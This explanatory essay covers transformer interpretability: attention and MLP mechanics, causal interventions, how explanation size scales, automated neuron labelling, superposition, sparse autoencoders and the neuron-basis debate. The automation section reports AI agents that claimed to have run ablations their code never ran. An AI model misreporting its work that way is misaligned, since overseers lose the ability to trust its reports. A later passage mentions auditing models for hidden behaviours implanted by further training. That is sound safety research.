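# Why transformer interpretability is hard: scale, distributed attention, and the gap between geometry and cause

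## What a transformer computes and what it would mean to explain an output

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of items, usually fragments of text, into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and updates those vectors layer by layer. Nearly all large language models are transformers, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. To write a whole answer, it picks one fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the numbers inside such a network produce its outputs.

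Interpretability research exists because nobody wrote down the procedure a transformer follows. Developers design a training process that adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, until its predictions become good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that in almost all cases the developers do not know what mechanisms this process produced. Anyone who has the weights can inspect all of them, and every intermediate number in every run, but that is not enough to explain an output. Following one short prompt from beginning to end helps show why.

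### One prompt, start to finish

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The steps below describe a standard decoder-only transformer, the design of GPT-3 and most of its successors. In this design, each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. Suppose that each of the eleven words here is one token. The model looks up a vector for each, the token's embedding, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. (Information about word order enters either here or inside the attention layers, depending on the model.) This embedding is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer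 Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. Each layer has an attention part and then an MLP part, so at any depth

stream = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

At the start, the vector at the final word "is" encodes little beyond the word itself. Without information from other positions, the model could only predict what usually follows "is". The words that matter, "legs", "spins" and "webs", are at other positions, and only attention can move information from them to "is".

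An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream vector x at every position by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query q, a key k and a value v, often of 64 or 128 numbers each. To compute its output at position i (here, the position of "is"), the head compares the query there with the key at every position j up to and including i:

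score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m)), summing over m ≤ i

The head then adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, brings the result back to the width of the stream:

output(i) = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

A head that put most of its weight on "webs" would copy some information about webs to the position of "is".

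Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices in these formulas matter only through two products. The product of W_Q (transposed) and W_K, called the QK circuit, determines which positions the head takes information from. The product of W_O and W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what it copies from them. They suggest a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all the attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In the second run, each head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads.

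The split between the QK and OV circuits causes errors that one can check for. Suppose a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", regardless of which word attends to "keep". So the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this sort in the weights of their small models.

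After attention comes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Every neuron u has an input vector and an output vector, both fixed once training ends:

MLP(x) = Σᵤ nᵤ × (output vector of u), where nᵤ = g(x · input vector of u)

Here g is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation nᵤ changes with the input and multiplies a vector that is the same for every input. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats the input vectors as keys and the output vectors as the values stored under them. For example, a neuron might respond to the combination of "animal", "spins" and "webs" and add a vector that represents spiders. Neurons in real networks rarely have such clear roles, partly because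 networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, in overlapping directions (superposition).

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the vector is a sum, the logit for "8" is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as one contribution from each head, one from each MLP and one from the original embedding. This decomposition is exact if layer normalisation, a rescaling step, is held fixed at the value it took in that run.

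This sum explains less than it seems to, because each layer computes its output nonlinearly from everything that earlier layers added. A component that writes "spider" into the stream might contribute nothing directly to the logit for "8" and still be necessary, because a later layer uses that information to compute the number.

Recent models also depart from the textbook design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several variants, including mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes a model with several parallel residual streams. Learned matrices mix these streams at every layer, so the model no longer keeps a single running sum. In the lab's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the 40 layers form a 20-layer causal encoder and a 20-layer decoder, and the decoder's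 long-range attention takes its keys and values from the encoder's final output instead of from each layer's own stream, so "decoder-only" no longer describes every leading open model. Researchers have started to adapt their tools, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) does for parallel streams, but the single-stream transformer remains the reference case.

### Why the full arithmetic is not yet an explanation

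Someone with the weights and enough time could redo every multiplication behind "8" and get the same answer. The record would be complete but nearly useless, because nobody could use it to predict what the model will do with "the animal that makes honey" without redoing all the multiplications, or to tell which numbers to change if the answer were wrong.

A transformer would be hard to understand even if its individual weights had obvious meanings. Elhage and colleagues studied a simple case, a one-layer transformer with attention and no MLPs. They multiplied out the matrices until every entry described a relation between tokens, such as how much attending to "keep" raises the logit of "mind". But with a vocabulary of 50,000, the OV table of a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare the result to a large database, because the algorithm is no longer a mystery but there is far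 too much for anyone to hold in their head. The entries can also mislead, since a head may have a weight of zero for some job only because another head already does it.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. The "keep in bay" case is a small success by this standard, because knowing how heads factor their work lets one predict a specific mistake and then look for it.

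A natural candidate for a comparable account of "8" has two steps, in which the model identifies the animal as a spider and then retrieves the number of legs a spider has. A rival account has only one step. Perhaps the training text paired webs with eight legs so often that "legs" and "webs" together produce "8" directly, without the model identifying a spider. Both accounts fit the output. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may run very different computations, one robust and one a brittle shortcut. Testing more prompts would help to separate the accounts of "8", though a large enough store of shortcuts can imitate a general method on any finite test. A more direct test is to change the model's internal representation of the animal and check whether the number of legs in the output changes to match.

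### Readable, predictive, causal

Research on language model internals often conflates three claims: that someone can read a property from an internal vector, that a pattern inside the model predicts the output, and that changing the pattern changes the output.

A property can be easy to read and useful for prediction without causing the outcome it predicts. For example, anyone can read a person's hair colour from a photograph, whether or not anything else depends on it. It also has some predictive value in medicine. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) cites a genetic study that links red hair to painkiller tolerance. But dyeing someone's hair will not change how painkillers work on them, because inheritance connects the two traits.

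An anaesthetist can still use hair colour to predict what to expect from the next patient without knowing any genetics. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* argues for the same approach to language models. It aims to predict how a model responds to new inputs, not to interventions, and reports that some causal experiments are misleading about which internal structures have predictive power. This approach seems reasonable, but the anaesthetist's rule fails when a patient has dyed their hair, and someone who knows only the correlation cannot tell in advance where it will fail.

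Testing a causal claim requires an experiment. An intervention is a change made to an internal value during a run to see what changes downstream. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value from a run on another input. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations.

The spider prompt comes from an experiment of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Claude models. The researchers first built a readout, the Jacobian lens, that translates a mid-layer vector into a ranked list of words. It uses an estimate, averaged over a thousand prompts, of how small changes to the residual stream at each layer shift the vectors at the final layer. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the list included "spider", a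 word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the stream's components along the spider and ant directions, left the rest of the vector alone and let the run continue. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

That is good evidence for the two-step account, at least on this prompt. However, the spider direction might contain a trace of "8", in which case the swap would insert the answer itself. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Across the prompts where swaps worked, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent, before the model had computed an answer. On 50 similar prompts, swapping the intermediate concept made the expected new answer the top prediction in 70 percent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The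 failures could mean that the models sometimes reach the answer by another route, or only that the lens captures the concept imperfectly.

Another experiment in the same study shows that some of the three claims can hold without the others. The researchers gave the model short passages, for instance in Spanish, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depends on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches languages partway. The language's name appeared in the readout at similar rates in all four tasks, and an observer who saw "Spanish" there could have predicted the language of the continuation. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the language as French and offered Victor Hugo in place of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish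 and still detected an inserted French sentence. For the continuation task, "Spanish" was therefore readable and predictive, but changing it had no effect. The sample was only eight passages, but the contrast between tasks was sharp.

A successful intervention supports weaker conclusions than people tend to draw from it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer correlate with refusal, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but an earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that intervening there matters under the tested conditions. They cannot conclude that they have found *the* refusal mechanism,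 or that the effect will hold up against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

After a failure, people usually want to know about one particular prompt, such as what change inside the model would have made it refuse the request. An average over a test set does not answer that. Researchers can run the same prompt again with one internal value changed, which shows what that change does on that prompt. Applying the result to another prompt requires assuming that the model handles both in the same way.

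## What grows with the number of parameters

Many people conclude that nobody can explain what a large model does simply because it is so large. The argument needs three premises:

1. A large model has too many parameters for anyone to inspect.
2. An adequate explanation of its behaviour would have to be roughly as big as the model.
3. Nobody could find an explanation that big, or use it if they had it.

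"Size" can mean four things here: the number of parameters in the model, the number of units active on one token, the length of the shortest adequate description of what the model does, and the labour or compute needed to find that description. These may grow at different rates, and the argument that scale makes interpretability hard works only if the description and the effort to find it grow as fast as the number of parameters.

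### Parameters stored and neurons used

Current models have too many parameters for anyone to inspect. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, more than any earlier open model. Someone who looked at one parameter every second would need about 89,000 years. In October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

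But Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and it uses only 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4 percent, on any one token. In 92 of its 93 layers, a router picks 16 of 896 small MLPs (the experts) for each token, and two shared experts process every token. Each expert has 3,072 neurons, so the 896 experts per layer contain about 253 million neurons across the 92 layers, and about 4.5 million of these run on a given token.

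Many active neurons have little effect on the model's predictions. To find out how many matter, researchers keep the most strongly active neurons in each layer on each token, set the rest to zero, and measure how much the model's loss rises. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 percent, the loss rose by 2.9 percent. For a model with a loss of 2, that rise would lower the typical probability of the right token from about 13.5 to 12.8 percent. This is a small change, but an average can hide serious damage on a few tokens, such as the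 one digit that makes a sum correct.

Goodfire's figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reversed the test by fixing the allowed rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measuring what share of its neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

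Both trends can hold because the number needed is the share multiplied by the total. The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons and the largest about 1.33 million, 36 times as many. The share shrank to 0.57 of its earlier value, and 36 × 0.57 is about 20, which matches the measured rise. The count would fall only if the share shrank faster than the total grew, and that did not happen in any of the four families:

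| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

So larger models have more parts that matter to a prediction, but the number of these parts grows much more slowly than the parameter count. Some of this growth may come from how it is measured. Larger models usually have a lower loss to begin with, so an allowance of 2.9 percent of that loss is smaller.

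The mixture-of-experts results are harder to interpret because they depend on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. Goodfire's test left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the same rule kept about 18 percent of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 percent.

Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models, especially when the router uses fewer experts. But an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost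 as selective. In those models, much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

These counts don't measure how long an explanation would be. An explanation must also state what the neurons do, and the next token may need different ones. But the test requires preserving the whole prediction, including grammar, style and every alternative to which the model gave a high probability. Explaining why a model answered "8" to the spider question requires only the part of the computation that affects that answer, which could be far smaller.

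### Chinchilla: a short explanation of a narrow skill

In 2023, researchers did not yet know whether they could find that smaller part in a large model. A leading study of a language model circuit had used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

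"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" studies how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. To answer one, a model has to work out which option is right and then produce its letter. When scored on the letter, Chinchilla got 68 percent right, while the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters got 25 and 26 percent, about the same as guessing. The paper examines only how Chinchilla gets from the answer to its letter, not how it works out the answer.

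Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, which makes 5,200 components. Because the final logits are a sum, the researchers could compute how much each component directly raised the logit of the correct letter. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 percent of the total positive contribution. As a check, they ran the model on one question and patched in the outputs of these 45 components from another question. Chinchilla then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the other question.

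The most interesting of the 32 heads are the "correct letter" heads. At the last position in the prompt, they attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. An earlier head supplies some of their information by moving it from the text of the right answer to the last position. The other heads seem simpler. Some attend about equally to all four letters, some attend mostly to one fixed letter, and a group near the end of the network seems to amplify information already present.

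The researchers then compressed the correct letter heads. After subtracting the average query and the average key, they could squeeze what remained into three dimensions without making the heads any worse at picking the right label. The keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the corner for the right answer. (Three dimensions are the fewest in which four points can all be equally far apart.)

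This looked like a code for an item's position in the list. If so, it should also work with other labels. It still worked after changes to the punctuation and the removal of the opening sentence. But with random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of the code was specific to A, B, C and D. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and these heads did not seem to contribute.

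The researchers also did not look inside the 13 MLPs to see which neurons were responsible. The two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect when the researchers patched them and let the rest of the network respond. Later layers might have compensated, but the researchers had no satisfying explanation.

Even so, this counts against the premise that an explanation has to be as big as the model. Fewer than 1 percent of the components carried out most of the last step, and three numbers per query and key were enough to describe how the central heads chose a letter. But this description was adequate only for ordinary questions with answers labelled A to D. It would have to be longer to cover other labels, and much longer to cover the knowledge behind the answers. The length of the shortest adequate description therefore depends on what it has to cover as well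 as on the size of the network.

How hard a transformer is to interpret also depends on how it is wired. The OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained so that the vast majority of their weights are zero. Their circuits are substantially simpler than usual. With ordinary wiring, even a small model can be hard to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a single-layer transformer and discusses how features that share a limited number of dimensions can end up with strong connections that do nothing useful, or even do harm. Someone reading the weights might mistake such a connection for part of the mechanism.

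The features a larger network adds may also be quite ordinary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, describes training image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and finding them broadly readable at every size. A small model might have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars. If language models grow in this way, their full description gets longer, but no entry gets harder to understand. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

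### Handing the labour to AI agents

Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a large model can require hundreds of millions of descriptions. As of 2026, AI agents could write them, and the cost of describing neurons one at a time grows only in proportion to their number. If an agent used a dollar's worth of compute per neuron, describing the 253 million in Kimi K3's routed experts would cost about $250 million. At a cent each, it would cost about $2.5 million. These prices are hypothetical, but the companies that train such models could afford similar sums.

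Whether the descriptions would be any good is a separate matter. An OpenAI project in 2023 had a language model explain neurons, and Cammarata, who started it, recalls that about 1.7 percent counted as interpretable by its most generous measure. Tigges and colleagues had agents experiment on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a description of each, then tested what a judge model could do with the description alone:

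- It could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- It could simulate the neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers removed the neuron and put the simulated strong activations in its place, they repaired 73 percent of the damage that was possible to repair.
- It could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

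The 95 percent figure is weaker evidence than the 73 percent figure because random text is an easy comparison. A neuron for Colorado would pass with the overly broad description "places in America". The test behind the 73 percent figure requires the right activation strength at the right token and measures the effect on the network. However, it applies only to strong activations, and weak ones are harder to describe.

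A description of when a neuron fires can also miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of its activations does not mention John. An agent can fix this by also looking at the neuron's output vector, but only if someone thinks to include that step.

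Agents can also be wrong about their own work. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed otherwise. Its speaker argues that researchers will also have to automate part of the checking, but do not yet have the tools to evaluate the agents that would do it. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* is more optimistic about interpretability than about most safety research, because a computer can often verify progress. That seems right for neuron descriptions, since anyone can run the network again to test a prediction without relying on what the agent said. It is much less clear how to verify automatically that a description covers everything that matters.

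If the agents succeed, their descriptions of Kimi K3's neurons will run to about 5 billion words at twenty words per neuron, which is more than anyone could read. But people rarely need to read all of a technical description to use it. An engineer investigating a fault in an operating system searches for the relevant code and reads that. A searchable description of a model could likewise help someone predict or correct its behaviour.

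Searching works best when people know what they are looking for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick out neurons relevant to harmful text. These neurons generally detected such text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Unexpected behaviour is harder to search for. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that part of the original motivation for interpretability was to anticipate problems nobody had yet seen, in situations unlike the training data.

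Some evidence suggests that neurons can help with this. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. Their method compares each neuron with the same neuron before that training, which greatly narrows the search. This comparison isn't possible for a behaviour the model picked up in its original training, because there is no earlier working version of the model.

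## Whether single neurons are the right units

Describing a model neuron by neuron makes sense only if each neuron has a function we can describe, and for several years most interpretability researchers doubted that. Their best-known example came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Polysemanticity is an observation that depends partly on the observer, who has to judge that cats and cars have nothing relevant in common.

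Superposition is a proposed cause of neurons that respond to several unrelated features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, which may be unrelated.

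### Three features in two dimensions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Three features, A, B and C, share two dimensions, and their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores the features by adding the directions of those that are present. It reads one back by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two, so each feature present lowers the readouts of the others. A ReLU then replaces negative readouts with zero.

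| Features present | Readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it recovers both at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the result is the same as if none were present.

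If the two dimensions are two neurons, the first neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Someone who looks only at that neuron cannot tell B from C, although the two neurons together distinguish all three features.

Whether this arrangement is worth its errors depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The network could avoid all interference by giving A and B a dimension each and ignoring C, which would cost an expected squared error of p. The 120-degree arrangement has a squared error of 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is

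0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

If each feature is present 1 percent of the time, sharing comes to about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for ignoring C. If each is present half the time, sharing is slightly worse (0.56 compared with 0.5). Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. Most features of language seem to be sparse, since almost any name, topic or idiom appears in very few sentences.

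Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress feature values into fewer dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When five features shared two dimensions and were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the five were equally important and each was present 5 percent of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions was never worthwhile, because nothing removed the interference. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

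A real layer has far more room for features than these examples suggest. According to a bound that Shi and colleagues review, the largest overlap between two directions is at least √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))) for d features in m dimensions. This minimum is 0.5 for three features in two dimensions, but only about 0.013 for 50,000 features in 5,000 dimensions. Small overlaps still add up if many features are present at once.

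### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

These results led many researchers to conclude that they could not interpret a network one neuron at a time. Language has an enormous number of sparse features, so a trained network probably stores them in superposition, with several features sharing each neuron. Features would share a neuron much more because they rarely interfere with each other than because their meanings are related. The inputs that activate a neuron would then look arbitrary, and researchers could not tell from a high activation which feature was present. To understand the network, they would first have to find the directions that represent features.

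The argument is weakest where it infers superposition from polysemantic neurons, which can have other causes. If two features each have their own neuron and their directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, though, and there are only two features in two dimensions. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with capacity to spare. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. But rotated features would be just as hard to read neuron by neuron, so researchers would still need to find their directions. The case for finding directions therefore depends more on whether neurons respond to multiple features than on whether superposition is the cause.

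The usual tool for finding directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned feature directions. A standard version computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

and trains the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, and the columns of D are the learned directions, each of length 1. The entries of f, called latents, give the strength of each direction on that input. There are usually many more latents than neurons. The squared distance penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the sum of latents penalises using many directions at once, and researchers choose λ to balance the two penalties.

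The penalty helps because it favours the network's own feature directions over the neuron axes. In the 120-degree example, the autoencoder needs latents of 0.5 and 0.87 to rebuild feature C from directions along the two axes, which add up to 1.37. With a direction along C itself, it needs only a single latent of 1.

It can also favour the wrong directions. In the same example, A and B add up to a vector of length 1. If the two often occur together, a single direction for the pair incurs a penalty of 1, while separate directions for A and B incur a penalty of 2. An autoencoder with spare latents could then learn a feature that the network does not have.

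In 2023 the method looked very promising. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which represent things such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who did not know which were neurons and which were features scored the features much higher for interpretability, while the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

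But the reconstruction is never exact, and its errors can matter a lot. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates the damage from replacing a model's activations with the output of one of the best autoencoders then available. The model's predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a computation through the network requires several autoencoders. An explanation of the reconstructed activations is therefore an explanation of a noticeably worse model.

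Another known fault is feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one of the network's features among several latents. For example, a direction for French might become separate directions for French recipes and French law. The number of features researchers find therefore depends partly on how many latents they choose.

High interpretability scores don't prove that an autoencoder's directions are the right units either. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers restricted training so that an autoencoder's directions barely moved from their random starting points. This autoencoder still scored close to a fully trained one on several common evaluations.

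### The case for reading neurons directly

These faults might be acceptable if neurons were hopelessly mixed. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that they are not, and that researchers had misread their own founding examples.

In most current language models, a neuron computes two dot products with the residual stream instead of one. It applies a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the result by the other, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the stream, and a negative one subtracts it. These two signs are called the neuron's poles, and they can play different roles.

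In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

The essay proposes "recursive generalization" to explain why many neurons nevertheless look polysemantic. In this account, a neuron comes to detect new patterns during training, each branching off from an earlier one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things, even though each step made sense.

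Under recursive generalization, each of the things that share a neuron has some connection to another, so knowing one helps a researcher make sense of the next. This help may be missing under superposition, where the things that share a neuron may have no connection except that they rarely interfere with each other.

The essay also returns to the neuron that responds to cats and cars. An older explainer, *What are polysemantic neurons*, argued that no shared property could explain this. If the neuron detected sleekness, for example, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but in experiments it responded only to cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The older test could rule out only the shared properties that somebody had thought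 of. The new explanation needs a similar test, to see whether other V shapes also activate the neuron.

A second famous example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination of neurons. They showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

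The most persuasive evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in a version with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data. If the original neurons were mixed because the network had too few of them for its features, these improvements should not have helped so much. But classifying photographs is a much narrower task than predicting text, so the result does not show that language models work the same way.

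In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues study language models and try to rely less on human judgments of whether a neuron's inputs look similar. For each neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output, then group cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "Tornado". They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but find that even these have only a few modes.

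Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs instead of the inputs that activate them. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so if it served two unrelated features, that vector should mix both. They used the Jacobian lens to translate output vectors into words, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The lens might miss a concept that is hard to put into a word, so the true rate could be higher.

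By this measure the "John" neuron, which looks polysemantic from its inputs, has a single job.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer. If they changed completely, researchers would need a separate dictionary for every layer.

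### What counts as one job

The figure of 90 percent depends on how strictly one counts. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technologies of the period. It has one job if only strong activations count, but may have three if weak ones count too. The figure also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages are treated as one thing or two. Cammarata concedes this, and kept the number in the essay mainly because early reviewers wanted at least a rough one.

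There is good reason to give strong activations more weight. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its effect through roughly the highest 3 percent and the lowest 3 percent of its activations. Studying those may be enough to predict a model's usual behaviour. Someone looking for a rare failure has less reason to ignore weak activations, because an average over ordinary text gives little information about rare cases.

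A more serious worry is that people may find connections that play no role in the network. When the *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions, a closer look often showed that the next word was "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it only looked at the preceding text. This correction is convincing, but researchers who look for a link whenever a neuron seems mixed will sometimes find a spurious one. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which examined the inputs that most strongly activated random directions in a model and found coherent patterns about as often as for real neurons.

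A neat list of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron is a natural unit. Testing whether a description can predict new activations or replace the neuron gives better evidence. The neuron descriptions in the companion paper did fairly well on these tests, but the tests used a different model and do not measure how many poles have a single function. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to check the 90 percent claim.

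The figure also should not be read as a rise from the 1.7 percent in OpenAI's 2023 project, because the model, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then. In that project, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* recounts, GPT-4 explained the neurons of a version of GPT-2.

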